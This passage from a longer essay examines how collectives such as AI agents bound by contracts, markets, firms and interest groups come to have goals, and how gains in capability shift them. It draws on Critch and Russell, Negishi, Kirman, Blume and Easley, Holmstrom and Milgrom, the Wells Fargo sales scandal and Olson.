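The agent can respond to each observation differently, so it maximises the whole sum by maximising the part for the observation it actually makes. In that part, each party's utility is weighted by the party's original weight times the probability the party gave to that observation, which is *w*_A P_A(*o*) for Alice and *w*_B P_B(*o*) for Bob.

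If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and she gave the observation a probability of 0.8 while he gave it 0.2, the products are 0.4 and 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. After three independent observations like this, the ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. Critch and Russell's theorem covers any finite series of observations and actions, and uses the probability each party gave to everything the agent has seen, given what the agent has done. If the parties share the same beliefs, their weights are always multiplied by the same number, so the ratio never changes and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

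Alice and Bob accept this arrangement because each expects to benefit from being right. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that keeps its weights fixed after seeing the cake can give both an expected utility of 27.

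The agreement is in effect a bet, and the loser may regret it. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. In their model, the parties can't control the agent once it starts work. The model also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs from the start and still disagree, although in practice Alice might take Bob's confidence as a reason to doubt her own beliefs. If they talked until they agreed, they would have nothing to bet on and the weights would not change.

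### A changed goal or a fixed contract

The shift from 50:50 to 80:20 looks like a change of goal caused by learning. Before the observation, the agent would have weighted Alice's and Bob's wishes equally. Afterwards, it will sacrifice a large benefit to Bob for a much smaller one to Alice. Someone who studied only its later choices would conclude that it mainly wanted what Alice wants.

Critch and Russell also prove a result that supports a different interpretation. Suppose an unseen coin toss has decided which of two worlds the agent is in. In one, everything works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true of Bob. The probabilities of the two worlds are the original weights. An agent that maximised expected utility in this situation would follow exactly the policy that Alice and Bob agreed on. For such an agent, the observation is evidence about which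 world it is in, and the numbers 80 and 20 are probabilities. Its utility function has not changed since the first day, so it has carried out one fixed contract.

The two interpretations differ on what the agent would do if it found that it had misread the observation. If its goal had changed, it would have no reason to change it back and would continue to favour Alice. An agent carrying out the contract would recalculate the weights, perhaps in Bob's favour. It would also object if Alice tampered with its sensors to increase her weight, even though it already favoured her. Bostrom's goal-content integrity would lead this agent to protect the contract rather than the current weights.

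The contract is therefore the better candidate for the agent's final goal, because it explains what the agent would do after every possible observation, while the 80:20 ratio explains its behavior after only one. If the contract is the final goal, the stability claim still holds. But predicting whose interests the agent will serve next year requires knowing the weights, which depend on capability because an agent with better instruments makes more observations. If Alice's beliefs are accurate and Bob's are not, her weight will grow relative to his until the agent serves almost nobody but her.

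Critch hoped these contracts would help rival nations share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. Under the terms of such a contract, a nation that made poor forecasts could end up with very little influence over the system.

### Wealth as a weight

Most economic cooperation takes place without any joint contract. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), Friedrich Hayek distinguished a market order from an economy in the strict sense, such as a household, farm or firm, where someone directs resources towards a single ranked set of ends. A market order has no such ranking. Its rules about property and contracts allow people to trade for their own purposes without having to share or even know one another's. Hayek held that the market serves all these purposes and has none of its own. If he was right, a market has no final goal that its capability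 could change.

A mathematical result seems to suggest the opposite. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed that an equilibrium of a perfectly competitive market maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note on the paper, quotes the rule that each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from one more unit of money.

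Each consumer buys a good until the last unit adds as much utility as its price would add if spent on something else. That amount is the price multiplied by the consumer's marginal utility of income. Negishi's weights divide each consumer's utility by that marginal utility of income, so the last unit of a good adds the same weighted utility whoever consumes it. Moving goods between people therefore cannot increase the weighted sum. An extra pound usually adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one, so richer people have larger weights.

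Logarithmic utility gives a simple case, because the marginal utility of income is then one divided by income and each person's weight is proportional to their income. Suppose one group of people wants only good *x*, another wants only good *y*, and producers can turn each unit of resources into one unit of either. The groups' utilities are log *x* and log *y*. If *s* is the first group's share of total income and *R* is the amount of resources, the market maximises

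*s* log *x* + (1 − *s*) log *y*, where *x* + *y* = *R*.

The maximum is at *x* = *sR*, so the share of resources that goes to *x* equals the first group's share of income. The table shows what happens when a new technology doubles resources.

| | Resources | Amount of *x* | Amount of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with income shares of 50:50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After, with income shares still 50:50 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
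| After, with income shares of 90:10 | 200 | 180 | 20 |

If both groups benefit equally, the market produces more of everything in the same proportions. If the technology mainly increases the first group's earnings, the share of resources going to *x* rises from 50% to 90%, even though nobody's tastes have changed. The second group then gets less *y* than before, despite the economy having twice the resources. A gain in capability therefore changes what this market pursues only if it also changes the distribution of income, but most new technologies help some people more than others.

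Negishi's weights describe what a market does, which doesn't mean that anyone ought to use them. Some climate-economics models use them to calculate which policy would be best for the world. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that this freezes the present distribution of income between regions, an ethical assumption that most users of the models know nothing about. Without that assumption, the models would recommend making incomes more equal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's paper argues that a good government would weight everyone's utility equally even if it could not redistribute income. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) examines how different regional weights change the best price for carbon emissions.

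Hayek and Negishi are compatible. Negishi's weighted sum is a description that an economist can work out once the equilibrium and its income distribution are known. No one in the market has to hold it as a goal, and a different distribution would require a different sum. Under the test proposed by Jørgensen and colleagues, a weighted sum counts as the market's goal only if it also predicts how the market responds to changes in its circumstances.

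### Why a market need not act like one consumer

Economists have often treated all the consumers in a country as one "representative" individual with a single utility function. Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this has no good justification. Even if each consumer is consistent, their total demand may be inconsistent, as in the following example.

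Two households each have a budget of 8. The first always buys four sacks of rice and spends anything left over on beans. The second always buys four sacks of beans and spends anything left over on rice. In January rice costs 2 a sack and beans cost 1. In June the prices are reversed.

| | First household | Second household | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 rice, 0 beans | 2 rice, 4 beans | 6 rice, 4 beans |
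| June | 4 rice, 2 beans | 0 rice, 4 beans | 4 rice, 6 beans |

Each household follows a clear order of priorities. In January, the households together spend 16 on six sacks of rice and four of beans, although four of rice and six of beans would have cost only 14. In June, they spend 16 on four of rice and six of beans, although the January combination would now have cost only 14. A single consumer who made these purchases would have preferred the January combination to the June one in January, and the reverse in June. No fixed utility function that gives some value to extra food can explain both choices.

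In 1953 W. M. Gorman identified conditions that rule out such problems. Total demand does not depend on how income is distributed if every consumer, rich or poor, would buy the same extra goods with an extra pound. The groups that want only *x* and only *y* do not meet this condition. Kirman mentions another special case, in which each person divides their spending in the same proportions at any income and everyone's share of total income is fixed. The *x* and *y* market fits this case while the shares stay at 50:50, and acts like one consumer who spends half their money on each good. If the shares move to 90:10, it acts like a different consumer, who spends 90% on one good and 10% on the other.

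Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that total demand in a market generally keeps little of the consistency of each consumer's demand. Kirman explains that only three properties carry over. Total demand changes continuously with prices, it depends only on relative prices, and the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they offer for sale. Apart from cases where some prices are close to zero, any pattern of demand with these properties could come from a group of perfectly consistent consumers. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch later proved that this remains true even if all consumers have identical tastes and almost identical incomes.

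These results show what could happen, and real markets may be more orderly. According to Kirman, work by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont suggests that differences between consumers can make total demand more regular. If people change their purchases abruptly but at different prices, the jumps partly cancel out. In one of Grandmont's examples, widely spread tastes produce well-behaved demand as long as people keep within their budgets, even if they don't maximise anything. The regularity then comes from the variety of the members and is little evidence of any purpose in the whole. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative agent who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only if individual utility functions have a very restricted form.

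Even a market that acts like a single consumer may have an apparent goal that conflicts with the interests of all its members. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which two people have fixed shares of total income, and a representative consumer makes exactly the same choices as the pair. The representative prefers the first of two situations, but both people prefer the second. The representative's utility function predicts what the two people buy together, but using it to judge which situation is better for them would be a mistake.

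The representative can also change when the rules do. Kirman cites a model by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe in which a regulator requires some investors to put up more of their own money when they buy shares. The representative investor who fits the market before the change no longer fits it afterwards and so gives misleading predictions of the regulation's effects.

Negishi's result and these later ones are compatible, because each equilibrium can maximise a weighted sum even if no single weighted sum is maximised by all of them. A market may therefore be very good at producing what people will pay for without having a lasting goal of its own. The stability claim doesn't apply to such a market, but we can still ask how its weights change.

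### Selection among traders

In financial markets, people who make good predictions tend to win money from people who make bad ones. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) analyses an example in which one of two events, A or B, happens each round. Traders can buy one security that pays 1 if A happens and another that pays 1 if B happens. They all have logarithmic utility, save the same fraction of their wealth, and divide those savings between the two securities in proportion to the probabilities they give to the events.

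The price of the security that pays on A is then the average of the traders' probabilities for A, weighted by their wealth. If two traders are equally rich and give A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the price is 0.5. If A happens, the first trader's share of the wealth rises to 0.5 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.8, and the second's falls to 0.2.

These numbers are the same as in the example of Alice and Bob, and for the same reason. With a complete set of markets, people can trade claims on every possible event, and any equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. The equilibrium therefore settles the traders' bets as a Pareto-optimal contract would, although the traders never sign one. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares in this example change by the same rule a person would use to update their confidence in competing theories. Prices become more accurate over time even if no individual trader learns anything.

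Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a more general result. In any Pareto-optimal allocation in the economies they study, only traders' beliefs and their discount factors determine who survives in the long run. A discount factor *β* measures patience. It is the value that a trader gives to utility in the next period compared with the same utility now. When events are independent and have fixed probabilities, each trader has a survival index,

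*s* = log *β* − *I*,

where *I* measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually consumes almost nothing.

Suppose the true chance of A is 60%. One trader knows this, and another thinks it is 50%, which makes *I* about 0.02 for the second trader. If they are equally patient and start with equal wealth, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's grows by about 2% a round on average, and after a thousand rounds she will almost certainly have more than 99% of the total. But if her discount factor is 0.95 and his is 0.98, her index is about −0.051 and his is about −0.040, so he survives despite his wrong belief while her share of the wealth shrinks towards zero.

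Accuracy and patience have different effects on a market's goals. Accuracy is a skill that a trader can use for any purpose. When wealth moves to good forecasters, the mix of goods stays the same if they want what everyone else wants, but if most of them happen to want *x*, the market will produce more *x*. Patience is partly a value, because a patient person gives more weight to the distant future. When patient savers gain wealth, the market directly becomes more responsive to people who care about later consumption. Selection among traders therefore acts on one of their values, whereas competition between whole firms acts mainly on the firms' conduct.

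Accurate traders may lose out if the market is incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade claims on every event. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how irrational optimists can push an asset's price so high that better-informed traders prefer to consume more and save less. This is the best choice for them, but it shrinks their share of the wealth. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) adds that selection for correct beliefs can also fail when consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds that in very large economies the shape of traders' utility functions can matter as well. A fast-growing, very large economy might therefore reward different traders from those who do well in the simple example.

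Even in complete markets, selection can only favour the best traders present. If nobody knows the true probability of A, and everyone is equally patient, prices move towards the belief closest to it. Prices can improve further only if new traders arrive or existing traders learn.

How a market's price becomes more accurate affects whether the weights stay stable. In the example of the two traders with probabilities of 60% and 50%, a government could return them to equal wealth after every round. If they went on betting as before, the weights would stay at 50:50, but the price would stay at 0.55 instead of reaching the true 0.6. If the second trader instead learned the true probability from experience, the price would become accurate, the bets would stop, and the weights would settle where his earlier losses had left them. Blume and Easley expect that in busy financial markets wealth moves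 faster than people learn, and that learning matters more in slow markets, such as the one for houses in a small town.

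## How incentives inside a firm shape what it pursues

A market coordinates people mainly through prices, while a firm relies more on instructions, targets and pay. Suppose the owners of a chain of hardware shops want a good return for many years. They elect a board, which appoints a chief executive, who gives each region a sales target. The regional managers divide the targets among their shops, and an assistant in one shop has to sell twelve paint rollers a day. Nobody has rejected the owners' aim, but the assistant can meet the target by pressuring customers into buying rollers, even if those customers never come back.

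At each step, someone acts on someone else's behalf. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) calls this an agency relationship, in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and lets the agent make some of the decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, and the agent can pay for guarantees of good conduct, but some divergence usually remains. Agency costs are the total spent on monitoring and guarantees, plus the principal's loss from the remaining divergence.

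Owners who care only about their return will therefore tolerate some decisions that don't maximize it. If another $3 million of audits would prevent only $2 million in losses from bad decisions, the audits are not worth buying. Cheaper monitoring would bring the firm's conduct closer to what the owners want, so in this simple case a more capable firm follows its stated objective more faithfully. Jensen and Meckling focus on owners and top managers but note that agency costs arise at every level of the firm, because a chief executive cannot perfectly control divisional vice-presidents either.

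### Three accounts of a firm's goal

Jensen and Meckling deny that the firm itself has motives. They define it as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals, including workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. The firm behaves like a market because its behaviour results from many people with conflicting aims adjusting to one another. They point out that people often mistake organisations for persons but seldom make this mistake about the wheat market. In *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling’s definition*, Gindis interprets the definition partly as a response to American society and politics in the early and mid-1970s.

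Richard Cyert and James March also started from individuals in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, 2019). They regarded a firm as a coalition whose members bargain over what it will do. Members receive "side payments" for their support, including money, authority and promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. The promise rewards the dean's supporters and also determines what the school will pursue.

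Such a bargain can leave contradictions unresolved. A factory's production staff may want long, steady runs while its sales staff want special orders. Cyert and March thought that firms often cope by pursuing their goals one at a time, so the factory might serve the production staff this quarter and the sales staff the next. The conflict lasts because nobody has to compare the two goals directly.

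List and Pettit argue that a firm can be an agent in its own right if it has working beliefs and motives and acts on them.

A firm can have a goal even though, as Jensen and Meckling rightly argue, its conduct results from an equilibrium among its members. In Jørgensen and colleagues' pollution simulation, conflicting votes produced each country's policy, yet a single utility function often predicted that policy well. Cyert and March's account is harder to reconcile with a single goal. A factory that alternates between steady runs and special orders might look inconsistent from quarter to quarter, but a longer record could show a stable compromise.

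The coalition account also gives a reason to doubt the stability claim. A firm often becomes more capable by bringing in people it needs, such as engineers or a large investor. If they can demand promises about policy in return, the firm takes on new policy commitments along with its new abilities.

### When shareholders agree on market value

Owners with different tastes may still want the same thing from their firm. The economist Irving Fisher worked out the conditions for this in 1930, a result now called Fisher separation. Suppose a firm must choose between a project that pays each shareholder $100 today and one that pays each $121 in a year. One shareholder wants to spend money now and another is saving for retirement. Both can borrow or lend at 10% interest.

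At 10% interest, the later payment of $121 is worth $110 today, more than the $100 the firm could take now. If the firm chooses the later payment, the impatient shareholder can borrow $110 now and repay the loan with the $121. The patient shareholder can wait for the $121, whereas $100 invested today would grow to only $110. Both are better off with the later payment, so they can tell the manager to choose the project with the highest present value and then arrange their own spending. This instruction stays the same if an impatient owner sells shares to a patient one, whereas the weight a market gives to each person's preferences shifts when wealth changes hands.

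The owners agree only about means, because each wants the money for a different purpose. Their agreement also depends on the markets available to them. An impatient shareholder who could not borrow might prefer $100 today. A farmer who owns shares but can't buy drought insurance may want the firm to choose a project that pays well in dry years, even if another has a higher market value. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, note that shareholders also disagree when a firm has power over prices or wages. A General Motors shareholder who is about to buy a car may want cheap cars, and one who works in the factory may want high wages.

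### Owners who care about harm

Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should follow the owners' wishes, which would generally be to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales accept that managers should serve shareholders but argue that many shareholders also care about harm to other people. In their example, a company can earn $100 without polluting or $150 while causing pollution that costs others $60. Let *λ* be the weight a shareholder gives to that harm, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for full concern. The shareholder votes for the clean option if

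100 > 150 − 60*λ*,

which requires *λ* to be greater than 5/6.

Friedman's conclusion holds if shareholders can deal with the harm just as well themselves. If the clean option only gave $50 of the company's profit to a charity that did $50 worth of good, shareholders could take the profit and donate it themselves. Often they can't offset the harm as effectively as the company could avoid it. Hart and Zingales discuss Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines, where spending the profits on gun control might do less good than not selling the magazines.

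A company's objective depends partly on how its shareholders exercise control. Suppose a company is worth $100 because investors expect it not to pollute. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for all the shares and announces that if he gains a majority, he will force out the remaining owners at a price that values the company at $110. A small shareholder has almost no influence on whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, selling brings the $120 price instead of the $110 price. If it fails, the shareholder can sell at the $120 price and buy back at the $100 price. Everyone therefore sells, including people who would have voted against pollution, and the bidder lets the company pollute and earns $150 from it.

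A buyer with the opposite aim would have to pay at least $150 for a polluting company and would lose $50 by cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". The drift depends on their assumption that people count a harm only when they feel responsible for the decision, and get no lasting satisfaction from preventing it. They add that American law now makes such two-price bids very difficult, and that common takeover defences in effect require a shareholder vote. In their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, they report that shareholders sometimes press companies to do things that may lower market value.

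A vote on the policy would give a different result from the takeover. The clean option wins if the median shareholder's *λ* is above 5/6. The same owners and technology can thus produce a company that pursues only profit or one that also weighs pollution, depending on the rule that determines who controls it.

Protecting a company's goal from takeovers can make the company less capable. A founder may fill the board with like-minded people and let them choose their successors, but this also makes incompetent managers harder to remove. Hart and Zingales think the method works well in charitable foundations, where most decisions concern which causes to fund, and poorly in companies, where efficiency matters more. Easier takeovers would help investors replace bad managers but would also expose the founder's aims to the next bidder.

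Competition can make a firm's owners more willing to choose clean production. Suppose a small firm can make 10 units at a cost of $4 each with a dirty method or $6 each with a clean one. At a market price of $8, choosing the clean method costs the owners $20 in profit. If competition lowers the price to $5, choosing the clean method means closing the firm, but the owners give up only the $10 they could have earned by polluting. In Hart and Zingales's model, they are therefore more likely to vote for the clean method. Workers and managers who want the firm to survive may object.

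### Paying for one task out of two

Even when the owners agree on an aim, they have to get employees to pursue it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Bonuses then affect how employees divide their attention as well as how hard they work. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the test does not measure.

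A shop assistant with made-up numbers shows how the model works. Let *s* be the effort the assistant puts into sales and *q* the effort put into good service. The personal cost of this effort is

*C* = ½*s*² + ½*q*² + ½*sq* − 6*s* − 6*q*.

The last two terms mean that the assistant enjoys some work of each kind and will do it for a fixed wage. The term ½*sq* means that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The firm can measure sales but not service, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* for each unit of sales effort. The assistant chooses the efforts that maximise *bs* − *C*. Setting the derivatives for *s* and *q* to zero gives

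*s* + ½*q* = 6 + *b* and *q* + ½*s* = 6.

The solution is *s* = 4 + 4*b*/3 and *q* = 4 − 2*b*/3, so each extra unit of sales effort displaces half a unit of service.

The table also includes a case where the firm has learned to measure service and pays for it too. Each unit of sales effort is worth 10 to the owners, before wages. The last two columns give the total value of the work if a unit of service is worth 8 or 24.

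| Sales bonus | Service bonus | Sales effort | Service effort | Value if service is worth 8 | Value if service is worth 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 72 | 136 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 84 | 132 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 96 | 128 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 | 204 |

With a sales bonus of 3 and no service bonus, the assistant works harder overall and doubles the sales effort, but service falls by half. This helps owners who gain little from service and hurts owners who depend on it. The assistant behaves the same way in both cases, so the change in behaviour alone cannot show whether the firm has moved away from the owners' goal.

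Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. For this assistant it becomes

*b* = (*B*ₛ − ½*B*_q) / (1 + ¾*rσ*²),

where *B*ₛ and *B*_q are the values of an extra unit of sales and service effort, *r* is the assistant's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the amount of random error in measured sales. The top line subtracts the value of the service that each unit of sales effort displaces. If service is worth 8, it equals 10 − 4 = 6. If service is worth 24, it equals −2, and the firm would like to discourage selling. But an assistant could easily hide sales to avoid a penalty, so a fixed wage is the best the firm can do.

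Sometimes work on one task makes the other easier, as when a teacher who drills basic skills finds it easier to teach reasoning. A bonus for the measured task then increases effort on both. At the other extreme, a builder renovating a home doesn't mind how he divides his hours between finishing on time and working carefully, so any bonus for finishing on time draws all his effort away from careful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if the job is worthless without care, the best contract of the kind they consider pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

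Actual contracts offer some support for the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the company at most 10% of sales and kept whatever remained after other costs, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically received no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. The restaurants were otherwise very similar. Under the model, the contracts differ because franchisees own the long-term value of their business and lose money if they neglect it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus could neglect it at the company's expense. However, this evidence is about pay and does not measure what each restaurant pursued.

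Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his research moved from a narrow focus on performance pay to employees with many tasks and the other ways firms direct them. Gibbons quotes his stronger conclusion that firms should typically avoid powerful financial incentives for employees and sometimes not use performance pay at all.

### Better measurement of one task or both

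The formula also implies that when a firm gets better at measuring only some of its work, employees may put less effort into the rest. Suppose service is worth 8 and *rσ*² is 4, so the best bonus is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If new sales records reduce *rσ*² to 4/3, the best bonus rises to 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Sales effort then increases from 6 to 8, service effort falls from 3 to 2, and the value of the work rises from 84 to 96.

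The firm has become more capable by its owners' standard, but it now treats its customers worse. The owners' goal has not changed, since they valued the work at 10*s* + 8*q* throughout. A customer who knew nothing about the records might reasonably conclude that the firm had stopped caring about service. To find out whether it had, an investigator would need to see what the owners did once service also became easy to measure. If they began to reward it, as in the last row of the table, service effort would rise to 6, more than the assistant provided before there were any bonuses.

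A gain in capability can increase or reduce the attention a firm gives to a neglected task, depending on which task becomes easier to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest ways to protect work that remains hard to measure. An employer can put the measurable tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weaker ones. It can also restrict activities that compete for an employee's time, which has much the same effect as rewarding the work it wants.

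Measurement helps only if the measure stays accurate when pay depends on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils test answers to improve her performance rating. In such a case, the incentive raises the score without increasing what the score is supposed to measure.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had this problem on a far greater scale. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion under the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which includes a statement of facts that the bank accepted as true. The statement covers the Community Bank, the division that served individuals and small businesses and produced more than half of the company's revenue.

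From 1998, Wells Fargo put more emphasis on cross-selling, which means selling additional products to existing customers. It told investors that it sold customers only what they needed, and in its 2012 statement of values it promised to start with the customer's needs. From at least 2000, it published a cross-sell metric, the average number of accounts and products per household, as evidence that the strategy was working. Growth in this metric affected the pay of some executives, including the head of the Community Bank.

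The head of the Community Bank introduced a model based on sales volume, and leaders raised the division's sales plans nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of the division thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted or would use. Managers responded by putting more pressure on their staff, many of whom feared losing their jobs if they missed their goals.

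Thousands of employees used illegal or unethical sales practices, many of which staff called "gaming". Some forged signatures and opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Others moved a customer's money into a new account so that it would count as a funded sale. Employees got credit for a bill-payment account only after the customer made a payment, so they encouraged customers to make token payments. The funding and payment requirements were meant to distinguish real sales from empty ones, but employees found ways to meet them without providing anything useful.

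Measuring customer satisfaction did not solve the problem either. Some employees altered customers' contact details, in certain cases so that the bank could not reach those customers for satisfaction surveys. Millions of customer accounts had a Wells Fargo email address or a generic, incorrect telephone number, or were linked to a branch or an employee's home address. A service bonus works in the shop example because the assistant cannot fake good service, but Wells Fargo employees under pressure to sell could interfere with the evidence of how well they served customers.

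The division's leaders knew about the gaming from 2002, when the bank fired a group of employees in Fort Collins, Colorado. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004. By 2012, some regional executives were regularly objecting to the plans, and a senior staff member suggested ending bonuses for accounts that never received money and debit cards that nobody used. The head of the division refused to change the sales model fundamentally. The Community Bank dropped product sales goals for employees in 2016, the year Wells Fargo settled with two federal regulators and the City of Los Angeles.

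### A new goal or new means

There is only weak evidence that Wells Fargo began with the goal of meeting customers' needs and later lost it. The needs-based policy appears mainly in public statements, some of them made when the division was already driven by volume. Bostrom requires that a motive influence decisions, so a policy that the sales plans contradicted would not count as one.

Another interpretation is that the bank wanted profit all along and changed only its methods. It told investors that cross-selling was the key to growth in revenue and earnings, which presents cross-selling as a means to profit. Ending the sales goals in 2016 also fits, because an organisation that wanted profit would likely drop a method once its legal costs were clear. But a profit goal doesn't easily explain why the division kept paying for accounts that its own staff considered worthless, or why it raised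 its sales plans as some products became less profitable.

Investors watched the metric and some executives' pay depended on it, so rising targets might still have helped the share price or those executives. According to the Department of Justice's statement, some senior executives thought the division's leader was unwilling to change course partly because of her focus on the metric. In October 2012 one wrote that she was "backed up against the wall" by it. These explanations can all be true of different people. Employees wanted to keep their jobs, the division's leaders wanted the metric to grow, and shareholders presumably wanted a valuable bank.

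The answer may also depend on which collective we consider. There is a strong case that the number of products sold was the Community Bank's working goal, because it guided plans and job evaluations even when staff could see that the accounts had little value. For Wells Fargo as a whole, the number looks more like a means to earnings and investors' confidence. The parent company could thus have kept its final goal while its largest division came to pursue a target that was only meant to serve that goal.

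The case is only limited evidence about the stability claim. Stronger pressure produced more recorded sales, but many were false, so they do not show that the bank had become more capable. A better test would be a firm whose real output rose after a change in pay or measurement, and whose managers then had to choose between the measured target and the owners' original aim. If the managers gave up the target once it stopped serving that aim, the target was a means. If they kept it knowing that it harmed the owners, and the owners could no longer make them change it, there would be good reason to think the firm had a new goal.

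## How better coordination changes the goals a group can pursue

A firm can pay employees to work towards an aim they do not share. In many other groups, the members all want the same result but none of them has a good enough reason to work for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless someone compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping. He added that this is true even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it.

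Suppose a tariff on imports would benefit all the farmers who grow a certain crop, and every $100 given to the campaign for it raises their total income by $1,000. With five equal farms, a donor gets back $200 and so has reason to give. With a thousand, a donor would get back only $1, so each farmer keeps the $100, even though each would gain $900 if they all gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the individual's reasoning, which is that one can benefit without paying if others have paid enough, and that one more payment won't make up the difference if they haven't.

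Each farmer here wants a higher income for their own farm. Copies with a common goal would not have this problem, because each would count the whole $1,000 as a gain.

Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) describes how some large groups overcome the problem with "selective incentives", which reward or punish people according to whether they contribute. Unions often make membership a condition of employment. Farm organisations in the United States collect most of their dues by deducting them from rebates that farm cooperatives and insurers owe their customers. Consumers and the unemployed have no comparable method, and Olson notes that they are hardly organised anywhere. A society therefore does not necessarily act on the interests that most of its members share.

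A goal that every member holds is not necessarily a goal of the group. If a thousand farmers all want a tariff but have no way to collect dues for a campaign, their shared wish has no effect on what they do together. If they later find a way to collect dues, they will begin to campaign, though none of them wants anything new.

### Patience and monitoring

Members who deal with one another repeatedly can enforce cooperation themselves. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two members each choose whether to cooperate on a joint project or defect by leaving the effort to the other. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns a member more points whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

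Now suppose they play round after round, with no known last round. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let *δ* be each member's discount factor, so a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3*δ* now. Permanent cooperation is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*).

A member who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good if

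3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.5.

If records arrive late and the other member notices a defection only after two rounds, the defector gets 5 twice before the punishment starts. Defecting is then worth 5 + 5*δ* + *δ*²/(1 − *δ*), and the same steps give 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*², so *δ* must be at least √0.5, or about 0.71. With a delay of ten rounds, the threshold is about 0.93.

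A pair with *δ* = 0.6 would therefore fail to cooperate when records are slow but could succeed when they are fast. Meeting more often has a similar effect. A member who values next year's payoff at only 0.4 of this year's could not sustain cooperation in yearly rounds, but in monthly rounds the same impatience gives a *δ* of about 0.93. Better technology can thus make a group able to cooperate even if its members care no more about the future than before.

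### More joint plans to choose from

Retaliation can support plans other than mutual cooperation. For example, the members could take turns defecting while the other cooperates. The member whose turn it is to cooperate expects 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, worth 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*²). Refusing would get that member 1 in every round, so taking turns is worthwhile if 5*δ* ≥ 1 + *δ*, which requires a *δ* of only 0.25. The members could also both cooperate except in every fourth round, when only the second member defects. The table gives the lowest *δ* that supports each plan.

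| Joint plan | Average payoffs | Defection noticed after one round | Defection noticed after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns defecting | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Second member defects every fourth round | 2.25 and 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

If *δ* is 0.6, fast monitoring makes the first two plans possible and slow monitoring rules out all three. If *δ* is 0.75, fast monitoring also makes possible the plan that favours the second member. Better coordination can therefore let a group exploit one of its members, as long as that member still does better than under permanent retaliation.

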